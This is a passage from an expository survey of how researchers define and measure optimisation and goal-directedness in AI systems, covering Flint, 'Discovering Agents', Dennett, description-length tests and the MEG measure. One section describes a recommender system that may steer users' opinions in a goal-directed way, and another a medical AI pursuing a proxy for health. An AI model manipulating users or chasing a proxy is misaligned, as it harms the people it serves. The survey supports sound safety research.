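Flint's main example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts an estimate in whatever direction reduces an error. The error is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2, and its slope is 4x(x² − 2). With a step size of 0.001, the program replaces its estimate x at each step by

x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²).

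Starting from 1, the estimate goes to 1.004, then to about 1.008, and rises slowly towards 1.41421. Each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error once the estimate is close to the answer. If someone overwrites the estimate with 10 while the program is running, the next values are 6.08 and 5.23, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if a value were overwritten in this way.

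Flint writes that the first guess can be any number whatsoever. For this program that is a mistake, as a few starting values show.

| First estimate | Next two estimates | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004, 1.008 | √2 |
| 10 | 6.08, 5.23 | √2 |
| −3 | −2.92, −2.84 | −√2 |
| 0 | none | stops at 0 |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30 | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.42, 13.46 | √2 |
| 23 | −25.48, 40.51 | grows without limit |

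The factor 1.008 − 0.004x² is positive when x is between about −15.9 and 15.9. An estimate in that range keeps its sign, so positive starting values lead to √2 and negative ones to −√2. The slope is zero at 0, so a program started there, or within about a billionth of it, stops immediately, as it would at a root. Starting values between about 15.9 and 22.4 from zero overshoot it at least once, then settle on one of the two roots, apart from rare values that land on 0. Beyond about 22.4, each step ends farther from zero than it began, and the numbers grow until the computer can no longer store them.

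This is consistent with the definition, which requires a broad basin but not an unlimited one. Flint himself points out that every basin has an edge. But whether the program recovers from a disturbance depends on how the observer describes the target. If someone overwrites the estimate with −3, the program converges to −√2, which is a failure if the target is √2 alone but a recovery if the target is any number whose square is 2.

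A commenter on Flint's essay found a way to exploit this freedom. An observer can add any number of extra variables to the description and stipulate that the system resets them all to zero at every step. This makes the basin as large as the observer likes without enlarging the target, so a trivial system can look like a very powerful optimiser.

### A ball, a tree and a robot

A ball in a valley meets the definition. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and still gets there if someone pushes it on the way. But it is robust only to changes in its position and speed. A barrier across the slope would stop it, and so would reshaping it into a cube. No part of the system does the optimising, and no microscopic change would make the ball roll to a different place.

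If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, and it is intelligent enough to lift the ball over the barrier, the system can cope with many more disturbances in the valley. But the system also has new weaknesses. Changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it, and another small change might reverse a sign in its code, so that it carries the ball to the highest point with the same skill. The square-root program is easy to redirect too, since changing the 2 in its error formula to a 3 makes it find the square root of three.

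A tree is more robust than either the ball or the robot in some respects. If someone cuts off its branches, it grows new ones, and it may even grow a new trunk after being felled. Flint argues that a tree cannot be divided into an optimiser and a thing being optimised. Its DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damaging the DNA in a few cells hardly affects the tree's growth, so the DNA is not a separate optimiser, though it may look like one. Making the tree grow leaves of another shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but it is not a part of the individual tree that steers its growth.

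So robustness does not indicate an explicit objective. The tree is very robust, but nothing in it needs to represent a full-grown tree and choose actions by that representation. Retargetability is a better clue. If a small change redirects a system while leaving its competence intact, something small in the system probably determines where it is heading, though that need not be an objective. For example, one can make a heating system keep a room warmer by turning up the dial or by tampering with the thermometer so that it reads too low. The second change leaves the setting alone and gives the system false information.

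Flint would treat the liver the same way as the DNA. The man, his liver and the economy together form an optimising system that tends to increase his bank balance, but Flint thinks it makes no more sense to ask whether the liver is the optimiser than to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Filan replied that this missed the question. He thought a liver clearly was an optimiser, because it reliably performs various bodily tasks, and had denied only that it optimises anyone's income. Flint's definition does not allow that conclusion because it assigns targets to whole systems. But people worried about an AI system usually want to know which part of a larger arrangement is pursuing which goal.

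### What the definition lets in and leaves out

Richard Ngo asked Flint about a large black hole in the middle of a galaxy. The matter around it tends to fall in, so the galaxy seems to be optimising for a bigger black hole. Flint agreed that the galaxy qualified as an optimiser, and conceded that the definition was therefore not yet a good one for agency. *Defining optimization*, a page from a research wiki on the theory of agents, similarly accepts that every attractor is an optimiser. It treats simple attractors as uninteresting and looks for a narrower class of agents among the rest. It adds that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

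Requiring the target to be small might exclude the dull cases, but whether a target is small depends on what we count. Flint uses this condition to reject things that merely run down, such as a hot rock cooling to the temperature of its surroundings. The temperatures match in nearly all possible arrangements of the rock's energy, so the rock is moving towards a very large set. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that the same is true of a ball rolling downhill. The ball's energy turns into heat, and there are vastly more ways to spread that heat among the atoms of the ball and the ground than to keep it as motion of the ball. The ball's target is small only if we count positions of the ball instead of arrangements of atoms.

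The definition also leaves out some things that look like optimisation. For example, a program can find the x that minimises (x − 3)² by setting the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and solving to get x = 3. It has no running estimate that someone could disturb as it moves towards the answer. John Wentworth raised this kind of program as an objection to Flint's definition. He thought it was plainly an optimiser, as was a program that tests many options in parallel and picks the best. Flint answered that such methods are rare in practice, and that even the quadratic formula needs a square root, which computers find step by step. Wentworth replied that those steps solve a smaller problem inside the main one. A system could optimise overall in a single calculation and use repeated improvement only for the parts, so its designers might make the parts safe without making the whole safe.

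Another commenter tried to save the definition by treating whatever was in the computer's output memory as the starting point and the correct answer as the target. The program then moves from a large basin to a small target in one step. Wentworth pointed out that this reading makes every deterministic program with an output an optimiser, and the commenter more or less agreed.

This gap matters for the chess program. Over a whole game, it behaves as Flint requires, since it heads for a win from many positions and adapts to the opponent's moves. But when it uses its scoring rule to choose a single move, the calculation may have no target to return to if someone alters a number partway through.

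Some goals, such as travelling as fast as possible, have no target set. Ngo suggested replacing the set with a utility function that the system tends to increase. Flint worried that every system would then qualify, as every system does under Shah's construction. Ngo's reply shows that disturbances can rule out some utility functions. If a rock in a box stays wherever anyone puts it, the only utility function that fits is one that ranks all its positions equally.

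### What if the actions had different effects?

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stop the water as well as a valve could, but it is not there in order to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) captures this difference by defining an agent, roughly, as something that would follow another policy if its actions had other effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems "moved by reasons".

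A thermostat shows how this test differs from Flint's. Suppose it switches the heater on whenever the room is below 20°C. The thermostat, heater and room together make an optimising system. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the temperature falls and then recovers. But if an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat switches it on at 19°C, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on. In Flint's terms, this disturbance has pushed the system out of its basin. For Kenton and colleagues, the failure also shows that the thermostat is not an agent, because something that switched the heater on in order to warm the room would stop doing so once it had the opposite effect, whereas the thermostat keeps following its old rule.

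But if the thermostat's designers had known about the rewired heater, they would have built a thermostat that switches the heater on when the room is too warm. So the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it does adapt, and the definition counts this combination as an agent. The result depends on whether the experiment leaves time for a redesign.

The same holds for systems trained by reinforcement learning. After training, the network's policy is usually frozen, so it will not change if its actions begin to have different effects. Retraining in the altered environment would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent and that the trained policy generally is not. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This recalls Tooby and Cosmides's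 warning against mistaking evolution's "goal" for the organism's. But predicting what a trained system will do after release requires applying the test to that system alone, without retraining.

### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turned the definition into a procedure that draws a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

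0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left with probability 0.30.

The graph contains the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each of these also has a *mechanism variable*, which describes how it comes about. The mechanisms are, in order, the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. The mouse must be able to learn about changes to the mechanisms, for instance by going through many trials after each change.

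1. Take any two variables, hold all the others fixed, vary one and see whether the other responds. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, the mouse's best choice switches to left, so there is an arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's rule. The best choice also switches if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side.
2. Separate ends from means. Arrange things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so the mouse's response to it cannot be for the sake of something later.
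3. Check that the mouse responds because of what its choice achieves. Arrange things so that its choice no longer affects its position. An agent's rule should now stop responding to the location of the cheese, because neither choice is better than the other.
4. Label the variables. The mouse's choice is a decision, because its rule responds to an end and does so only while the choice has effects. Getting the cheese is the utility that the decision serves.

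Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent chooses optimally after every change the experimenter makes. Real mice and neural networks will not always do so. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions.

The method can correct mistakes about the aims of an AI system. Suppose a recommender system chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its user, instead of actual clicks. According to an earlier analysis, such a system has no incentive to change the user's opinions, because the predictions rest on a model of the user's original views. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that developers usually build the user model from data on how past users behaved. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the data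 would change, and so would the model and the system's policy. The system's behaviour therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which suggests that it may be influencing them in a goal-directed way.

### Limits of the causal test

With n variables that take two values each, the simplest version of the procedure may have to run experiments on n(n − 1) · 2ⁿ⁻² combinations, which is about 100 million for 20 variables. Kenton suggested in a comment that researchers could merge variables to reduce this number. He expected that merging would not affect whether the procedure finds any agency, but that it could change the number of agents and which variables count as decisions or utilities.

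The labels "decision" and "utility" depend on which variables the modeller includes, even in a small model. Suppose a model contains a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. The blueprint is then a decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out the readings instead. Both labels are reasonable, since someone chose the blueprint to get a particular thermometer and chose the thermometer to get correct readings. But an observer cannot infer from the label "utility" what the designer ultimately wanted.

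The procedure also fails for some arrangements of agents. If a human and a robot share the same utility, it identifies them as a single agent. It can miss an agent whose decision affects its own utility only through another agent's reaction.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom had also worked on "Discovering Agents", raised a more basic objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The earlier paper's procedure needs someone to say which variables are mechanisms, and nothing in the definition settles this. They described a mouse problem with and without mechanism variables, keeping the causal structure the same, and the procedure found an agent only in the version that had them. They also objected that it gives a yes-or-no answer where one would expect degrees, and that it is a theoretical construction researchers cannot readily apply. Their alternative measures how well a goal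 predicts behaviour.

A more complex thermostat shows why the missing definition matters. Ten minutes after switching the heater on, it checks the room's temperature and reverses its rule if the room has become colder. When the electrician rewires the heater, this thermostat changes the temperatures at which it switches the heater on. It could equally well be described as adapting its policy or as following a single longer rule that includes the check and the reversal. Its behaviour is the same under both descriptions, but only the first makes it an agent. The same question arises for a frozen neural network that reacts to evidence that its actions are having new effects.

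Even a clear pass does not show that a system has an explicit objective. The mouse could pass by tallying how often each direction had led to cheese and going whichever way had the better record, without needing to represent the three squares or predict anything about them. A system with an explicit objective can also fail the test. The chess program chooses its moves by a scoring rule, but its code also fixes how the pieces move. If the players agreed that rooks could now move diagonally, the program would go on planning for the old game until a programmer updated it. It would fail because it could not learn what its moves now did, even though the objective in its code still determined its choices.

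## Can goal-directedness be measured by how well a goal predicts behaviour?

The chess program fails the causal test, but under the ordinary rules the easiest way to predict its moves is to assume it wants to win and look for a good move. Several researchers use this kind of predictive success to measure goal-directedness. They compare how well an observer can predict a system's behaviour from a goal with how well the observer can predict it from something else, such as a description of its mechanism or pure chance.

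### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the observer relies on what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction is no longer safe and the observer has to use the physical stance.

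The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. In a typical chess position, this narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

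Beliefs and desires add no predictive power if the observer already knew what an object would do and chose them to fit. Dennett excluded a lectern for this reason. It stays where it is, as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there, but the observer already knew that it would stay put. Without this exclusion, the test would seem to count everything as goal-directed. The utility function fitted to the twitching robot fails in the same way, since it predicts nothing that the robot's list of random numbers did not.

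A harder objection is that goals would then depend on the observer's ignorance. The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised it by imagining Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating the paths of particles, without needing to mention desires. Dennett answered that Martians who tracked only the particles would not see what different ways of performing the same action have in common. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, for example, countless other finger movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to take up the intentional stance, but Dennett considered the facts about whether it succeeds "perfectly objective".

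Dennett denied, however, that there must always be a further fact about what someone believes or wants. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Their predictions usually agree but sometimes conflict, even about important decisions, and each observer treats his own failed predictions as noise. If both interpretations do equally well in the long run and neither observer can improve his by studying his failures, then on Dennett's view nothing deeper makes one of them the true account of Ella's mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs would be real only if they corresponded to structures in the brain, in which case examining the brain could settle the dispute. People who look for an explicit objective inside a neural network are closer to Fodor on this point.

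### Goals as short descriptions

Dennett also gave a test for whether a pattern in data is real. It is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots that form five vertical bars, with a few dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Giving the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. As the number of wrong dots rises, the list of exceptions grows until the rule saves nothing.

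Ronny Fernandez used description length to answer Shah's argument that every system maximises some utility function. Two programs could predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other contains a model of the world and a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the twitches cause, and works out which action scores highest. The second program is longer and predicts no better. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser. The choice of programming language can change the comparison, but only by a fixed amount, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length.

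Fernandez also suggested a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to an observer if attributing a goal to it is the observer's best practical way to predict it. Shah objected that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet this gives them no reason to fear that laptops will take over the world. Fernandez replied that the definition was meant to include harmless things such as mice, and that the danger increases with the power of the optimiser the best model describes. This answers the objection about danger, but the definition still depends on the observer.

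*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* quantifies the comparison of lengths by taking the length of the shortest program that reproduces the system's behaviour and subtracting the length of the shortest description that goes through a utility function. That description consists of the utility function and the extra information needed to pick out this system's behaviour from all the behaviour that would satisfy the function equally well. The extra information must be counted because a utility function that assigns 0 to everything is extremely short and every system maximises it.

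Suppose a delivery robot's behaviour takes 50,000 bits to reproduce, its goal takes 2,000 to describe, and singling out its way of achieving that goal takes another 8,000. The margin is then 50,000 − 10,000 = 40,000 bits, plus a constant for the bits needed to turn a program into a utility function that rewards following it. A pocket calculator has almost no margin, because describing the goal of giving its answers takes as many bits as describing how it gives them. The essay places humans in between, and uses this to explain why people often call them "adaptation executors" and not "utility maximizers".

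Nobody can calculate this margin exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a given behaviour. The measure also requires a utility function that makes the system's actions optimal, so the description must account for every mistake a clumsy robot makes.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replaced the comparison of lengths with a comparison of probabilities. An observer considers two hypotheses about a system. It may be a device, which responds to its inputs by a fixed rule, or an agent, which chooses actions that serve some goal. Each hypothesis covers many possible systems, and the observer averages over them to find how probable the observed actions would be. If both hypotheses start with a probability of one half, then

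P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) ÷ [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)].

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle responds only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations. It has four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ deterministic devices, or roughly 10¹⁴. Treated as an agent, the triangle knows the grid and wants to reach one of the four balloons, but sometimes fails to make the best move. The calculation averages over all possible error rates.

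Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right along an empty corridor, and each step is the single best move for reaching the red balloon and a bad move for reaching any other balloon. If its goal is red, averaging over the error rates gives these ten moves a probability of 1/11. Each colour has a prior probability of 1/4, so the agent hypothesis gives the moves a probability of about 1/44. For a device, every step occurs in the same situation, with an empty cell ahead and the last move to the right. Averaging over the ways a device might respond gives the moves a probability of 3!·10!/13! = 1/286. The odds are therefore about 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent.

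The results for longer paths appear below as the negative natural logarithm of the probability under each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better explanation. Each unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
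| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then changing to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The wandering path to the blue balloon gives odds of about 98,000 to 1 for an agent, while the perfect path to the magenta one gives only about 940 to 1. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so reaching it is strong evidence of an agent even when the path wanders. The triangle that changed goals counts as an agent only because the agent hypothesis in that test allowed such changes. Without them, its score as an agent was 92.1, and the test favoured the device hypothesis.

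For the random path, a guess that treats all four moves as equally likely scores 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis. But the formula divides the probability between only those two hypotheses, and it gives the device 92%. A verdict of "device" or "agent" can therefore mean only that the other explanation was worse.

Orseau and colleagues also considered a much broader set of devices: every possible computer program, with shorter programs more probable. Such a program may contain a general planner with a goal written into it. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of the planner to the description, no matter how long the observer watches. A similar limit should apply to the telos margin. One remedy is to penalise programs for their running time as well as their length, but if agents' planning time is not penalised, everything may then look like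 an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggested penalising complicated goals more heavily. The observer can adjust these penalties, so the verdict is only as well justified as the choice of penalties, and they describe the probability as subjective.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues had objected to the yes-or-no answer of "Discovering Agents". In 2024 they proposed a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares a goal with pure chance instead of with a device. Under MEG, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that its choices are easier to predict by assuming that it is optimising that function.

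A utility function alone does not say how a less than perfect optimiser would behave. To fill this gap, the method takes every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve and finds the most random policy that achieves it. "Most random" here means having the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choices are. The idea is to assume nothing about the system except how well it does. When there is just one decision to make, these policies choose action d in situation s with a probability proportional to

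exp(β · E[U | d, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the action. The number β describes how strongly expected utility governs the choice. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy settles on the best action.

The score is the predictive advantage of the best of these models over uniform guessing:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln p(chosen action) − ln(1/n)].

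Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the action the system chose, n is the number of available actions, and the sum is over all decisions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row, with cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let the utility be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model then goes towards the cheese with probability

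exp(β) ÷ [exp(β) + exp(−β)].

This equals 0.8 when exp(2β) = 4, so the best model has β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the mouse's choice is

0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A uniform guess gives ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would be perfectly predictable, with an average of 0, and would score the maximum of 0.69. A mouse that gets the cheese four times out of five therefore scores a little over a quarter of the maximum.

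MacDermott and colleagues proved that the measure has several desirable properties. A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores 0. The maximum score is the sum of ln n over all decisions, so longer tasks can provide more evidence. Doubling every utility does not change the score, because the best β is then half as large. With β fixed at 1, a mouse that always got the cheese would score higher for the doubled utility than for the original. A system also scores 0 for anything it cannot influence.

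An algorithm for tasks with many steps looks for the best β by repeated adjustment.

1. Start with some value of β.
2. Work backwards from the last step to find how valuable each action is in each situation, on the assumption that the later choices will follow the same imperfect policy.
3. Turn these values into probabilities with the exponential formula.
4. Compare the expected utility of the real system with that of the model. If the real system does better, raise β, and if it does worse, lower β.
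5. Repeat until the two match, then calculate the score.

In the mouse example, a model with β = 0 has an expected utility of 0, while the mouse has 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The algorithm raises β until the model also reaches 0.6, at β = ln 2. If the observer does not know the utility function, a second algorithm represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network along with β. This search can get stuck before it finds the best function, so its result is a lower bound.

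### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, and the squares between those corners are a cliff. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind will carry it one square further up than its move would have. It receives 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else.

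One experiment tested policies that usually chose the best action but sometimes acted at random. With 10% random actions the score for the true reward was 2.4, and with 50% it was 0.20. When the algorithm could search for any reward that depended on the square, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9. The large gap between the two scores at 10% probably comes from the model's assumption about mistakes. A model with a high β makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but these policies moved at random just as often next to the cliff as anywhere else.

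In the other experiment, the policies were always optimal, and the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Best score found for any reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward fell by more than 40% as the goal grew larger, although it rose slightly between three squares and four. Many policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. In the first row, the second column is lower than the first, which is possible only because the search missed a better function.

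The last row is more troubling for anyone who wants to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. The researchers had calculated the policy in that row to be optimal for a goal of four squares. The policy always headed for the nearest of them, so a narrower goal containing only the nearest squares predicted its behaviour much better, scoring 35.4 against 18.9. The measure therefore favoured a goal that described the policy's behaviour better but was not the one the researchers had used to derive it.

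### Means that look like ends

A similar confusion can arise between an end and a means to it. Suppose a system's decisions are connected to a final target, causally or otherwise, only through certain intermediate variables. MacDermott and colleagues proved that the system must then be at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variables as towards the target. They call the intermediate variables pseudo-terminal goals.

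The proof constructs a utility function for the intermediate variables. It gives each of their possible states s the utility that s leads to on average:

U(s) = Σₜ P(t | s) · U(t),

where t runs over the possible states of the target. Because the decisions make no further difference once s is known, every policy has the same expected utility under the new function as under the old one. The model policies for the target are therefore also model policies for the intermediate variables, and the second set of models can only predict as well or better. In the researchers' phrase, an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow.

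The condition about other connections fails if the observer records only the mouse's final position. That position lies causally between the mouse's choice and whether it gets the cheese, but the cheese's location affects both the choice and the result. A mouse that always gets the cheese ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, so no utility function over its position alone predicts its choices better than chance. It scores 0 for position and 0.69 for cheese. If the observer also records the cheese's position, the condition holds and the theorem applies.

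This helps anyone monitoring an AI system, because signs of a long-term goal should show up in the near future. It also means that a high score for some variable, such as the amount of money in an account, does not show whether the system pursues money for its own sake or to buy something else.

### Avoiders and twitchers

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is perfectly predicted by a model with an extremely negative β, which makes the worst action the most likely. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the measure is meant to capture how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is no more accidental than consistently finding it. Anyone who dislikes the result can make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random. For safety purposes, the unsigned score may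 be better if what matters is whether the system is steering at all, but whoever uses it has to check separately whether the system is steering towards the goal or away from it.

The other odd result repeats Shah's construction. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the observer allows a wide enough class of utility functions. The function that gives a point for each correct twitch predicts every move of the twitching robot. For the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would not be very informative. One remedy is to choose target variables that exclude the system's actions, such as the squares of a grid. Another is to penalise complicated utility functions, as the description-length tests do.

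Either remedy requires the observer to make a decision. A system's score may be misleadingly low if it is working hard towards something that nobody has thought to measure. Recording a variable coarsely, for instance as whether there is cheese instead of how much, can also change the score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and note that a system may be goal-directed even if those variables provide no evidence of it.

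### In the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) concluded that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They began with technical cases. If there is no cheese on the grid, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so every mouse seems to pursue it optimally. The same happens if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. But the measure assigns 0 in both cases, because no choice affects the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, because the mouse's behaviour in these cases gives no evidence either way.

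The point about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, only the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. In general, it is hard to distinguish a goal from the same goal with an extra condition, such as winning a tennis match and winning it in under an hour. An experimenter can separate some of the mouse's possible goals by offering a different cheese or feeding the mouse first. But there are always more conditions to test, and the four-square goal in CliffWorld shows that the problem arises even on a grid of 40 squares.

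They also object that the causal models behind the measure allow only one decision-maker. If two mice choose at the same moment and each responds to what the other does, the arrows between their decisions form a loop, which the models do not allow. If the mice compete, one that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, and its rival has to guess which. Game theory can represent such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible strategies. If one mouse acts from habit, an observer could still use the measure by holding that mouse's policy fixed and treating it as part of the other's environment. The result would be misleading if that mouse adapts to the other.

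Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be identified by examining a system's internals. Different systems may pursue the same goal through different internal arrangements, and some goals depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese but be aware only of looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance. This is limited evidence about goals, because classifying data points doesn't involve choosing actions to achieve an outcome. The classifier was also given only the raw weights, not the activity they produce. The result does suggest that a network's purpose may not be apparent from its weights without further analysis.

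They propose studying systems in realistic simulations, where an observer can watch for features such as persistence without first defining a goal. They also accept that the existing measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them. This leaves them closer to Dennett than their title suggests. Once an observer has fixed the variables, the environment and the class of utility functions, the score does not depend on anyone's opinion. But they have shown that there is no neutral way to make these choices, so calling a system "highly goal-directed" without stating them is incomplete.

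### Predictions outside the observed conditions

A high score describes behaviour in the conditions where the observer measured it. Two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. For safety, what a system will do in conditions nobody has yet observed matters more.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how well an observer could predict a system's choices in a new environment under very favourable assumptions. They assume that the system chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to its world model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. They also assume that the observer knows the system's utility function and has unlimited data from the training environment.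 Even then, the system's choices in a new environment may be impossible to predict.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure, which can be at level 0 or level 1, also affects whether patients recover. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, and that only types 1 and 4 naturally have blood pressure at level 1. Among these, treatment B cures both types and treatment A cures only type 4. Now everyone starts taking a second drug that sets blood pressure to level 1. Nobody has ever seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond at that level, so the AI's world model may contain either of these assumptions:

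- Treatment B would cure types 3 and 5, and treatment A would cure none of the three. B then cures 80% of all patients and A cures 20%, so the AI chooses B.
- Treatment A would cure all three types, and treatment B would cure none of them. A then cures 80% and B cures 40%, so the AI chooses A.

Both world models fit everything that happened in training. The observer knows that the AI's goal is to cure patients, and this goal is the same under either model, but the AI's choice depends on a belief that its past behaviour didn't reveal.

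The data rule out some possibilities. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients and give B an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 in the overall cure rate. The other 60% could shift this by up to 0.6 in either direction, so the AI must believe that B's advantage is between −0.4 and 0.8. An observer can be sure the AI will not choose A only if the whole range lies above zero. This could happen if the new condition had been common in training. For example, if 80% of patients had naturally been at level 1, and B's cure rate in that group had been 50 percentage points higher than A's, B's known advantage would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The other 20% could reduce this by at most 0.2, so B would still have the higher overall cure rate.

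Bellot and colleagues proved exact conditions of this kind. Observing the system in several environments narrows the range. If the system learns that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. They also considered a medical AI that had learned to pursue a proxy for health, such as its own measure of how a disease was progressing. If the proxy almost always agrees with actual health when the patient is well, the range becomes wider but still excludes some beliefs. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to health, the range doesn't exclude any beliefs.

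These are worst-case results, since they allow any world model that fits the data. An observer may know something about how blood pressure affects recovery, and Bellot and colleagues show that such knowledge narrows the range further. Preferring simple world models to contrived ones, as Orseau and colleagues do with programs, might also narrow it, but this assumes that training produces simple world models, which behaviour in the old environment cannot confirm.

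### What a high score implies about the inside

MEG depends only on a system's policy and its environment, so two systems with the same policy receive the same score. The tic-tac-toe player that searches and the one that looks up its moves in a complete table therefore score the same as long as the rules don't change. Orseau and colleagues give a larger example in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its policy network, a neural network, plays at a high level without searching through continuations. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. The goal describes the network's play very well, but that alone is no reason to think the network represents winning and uses that representation to choose moves.

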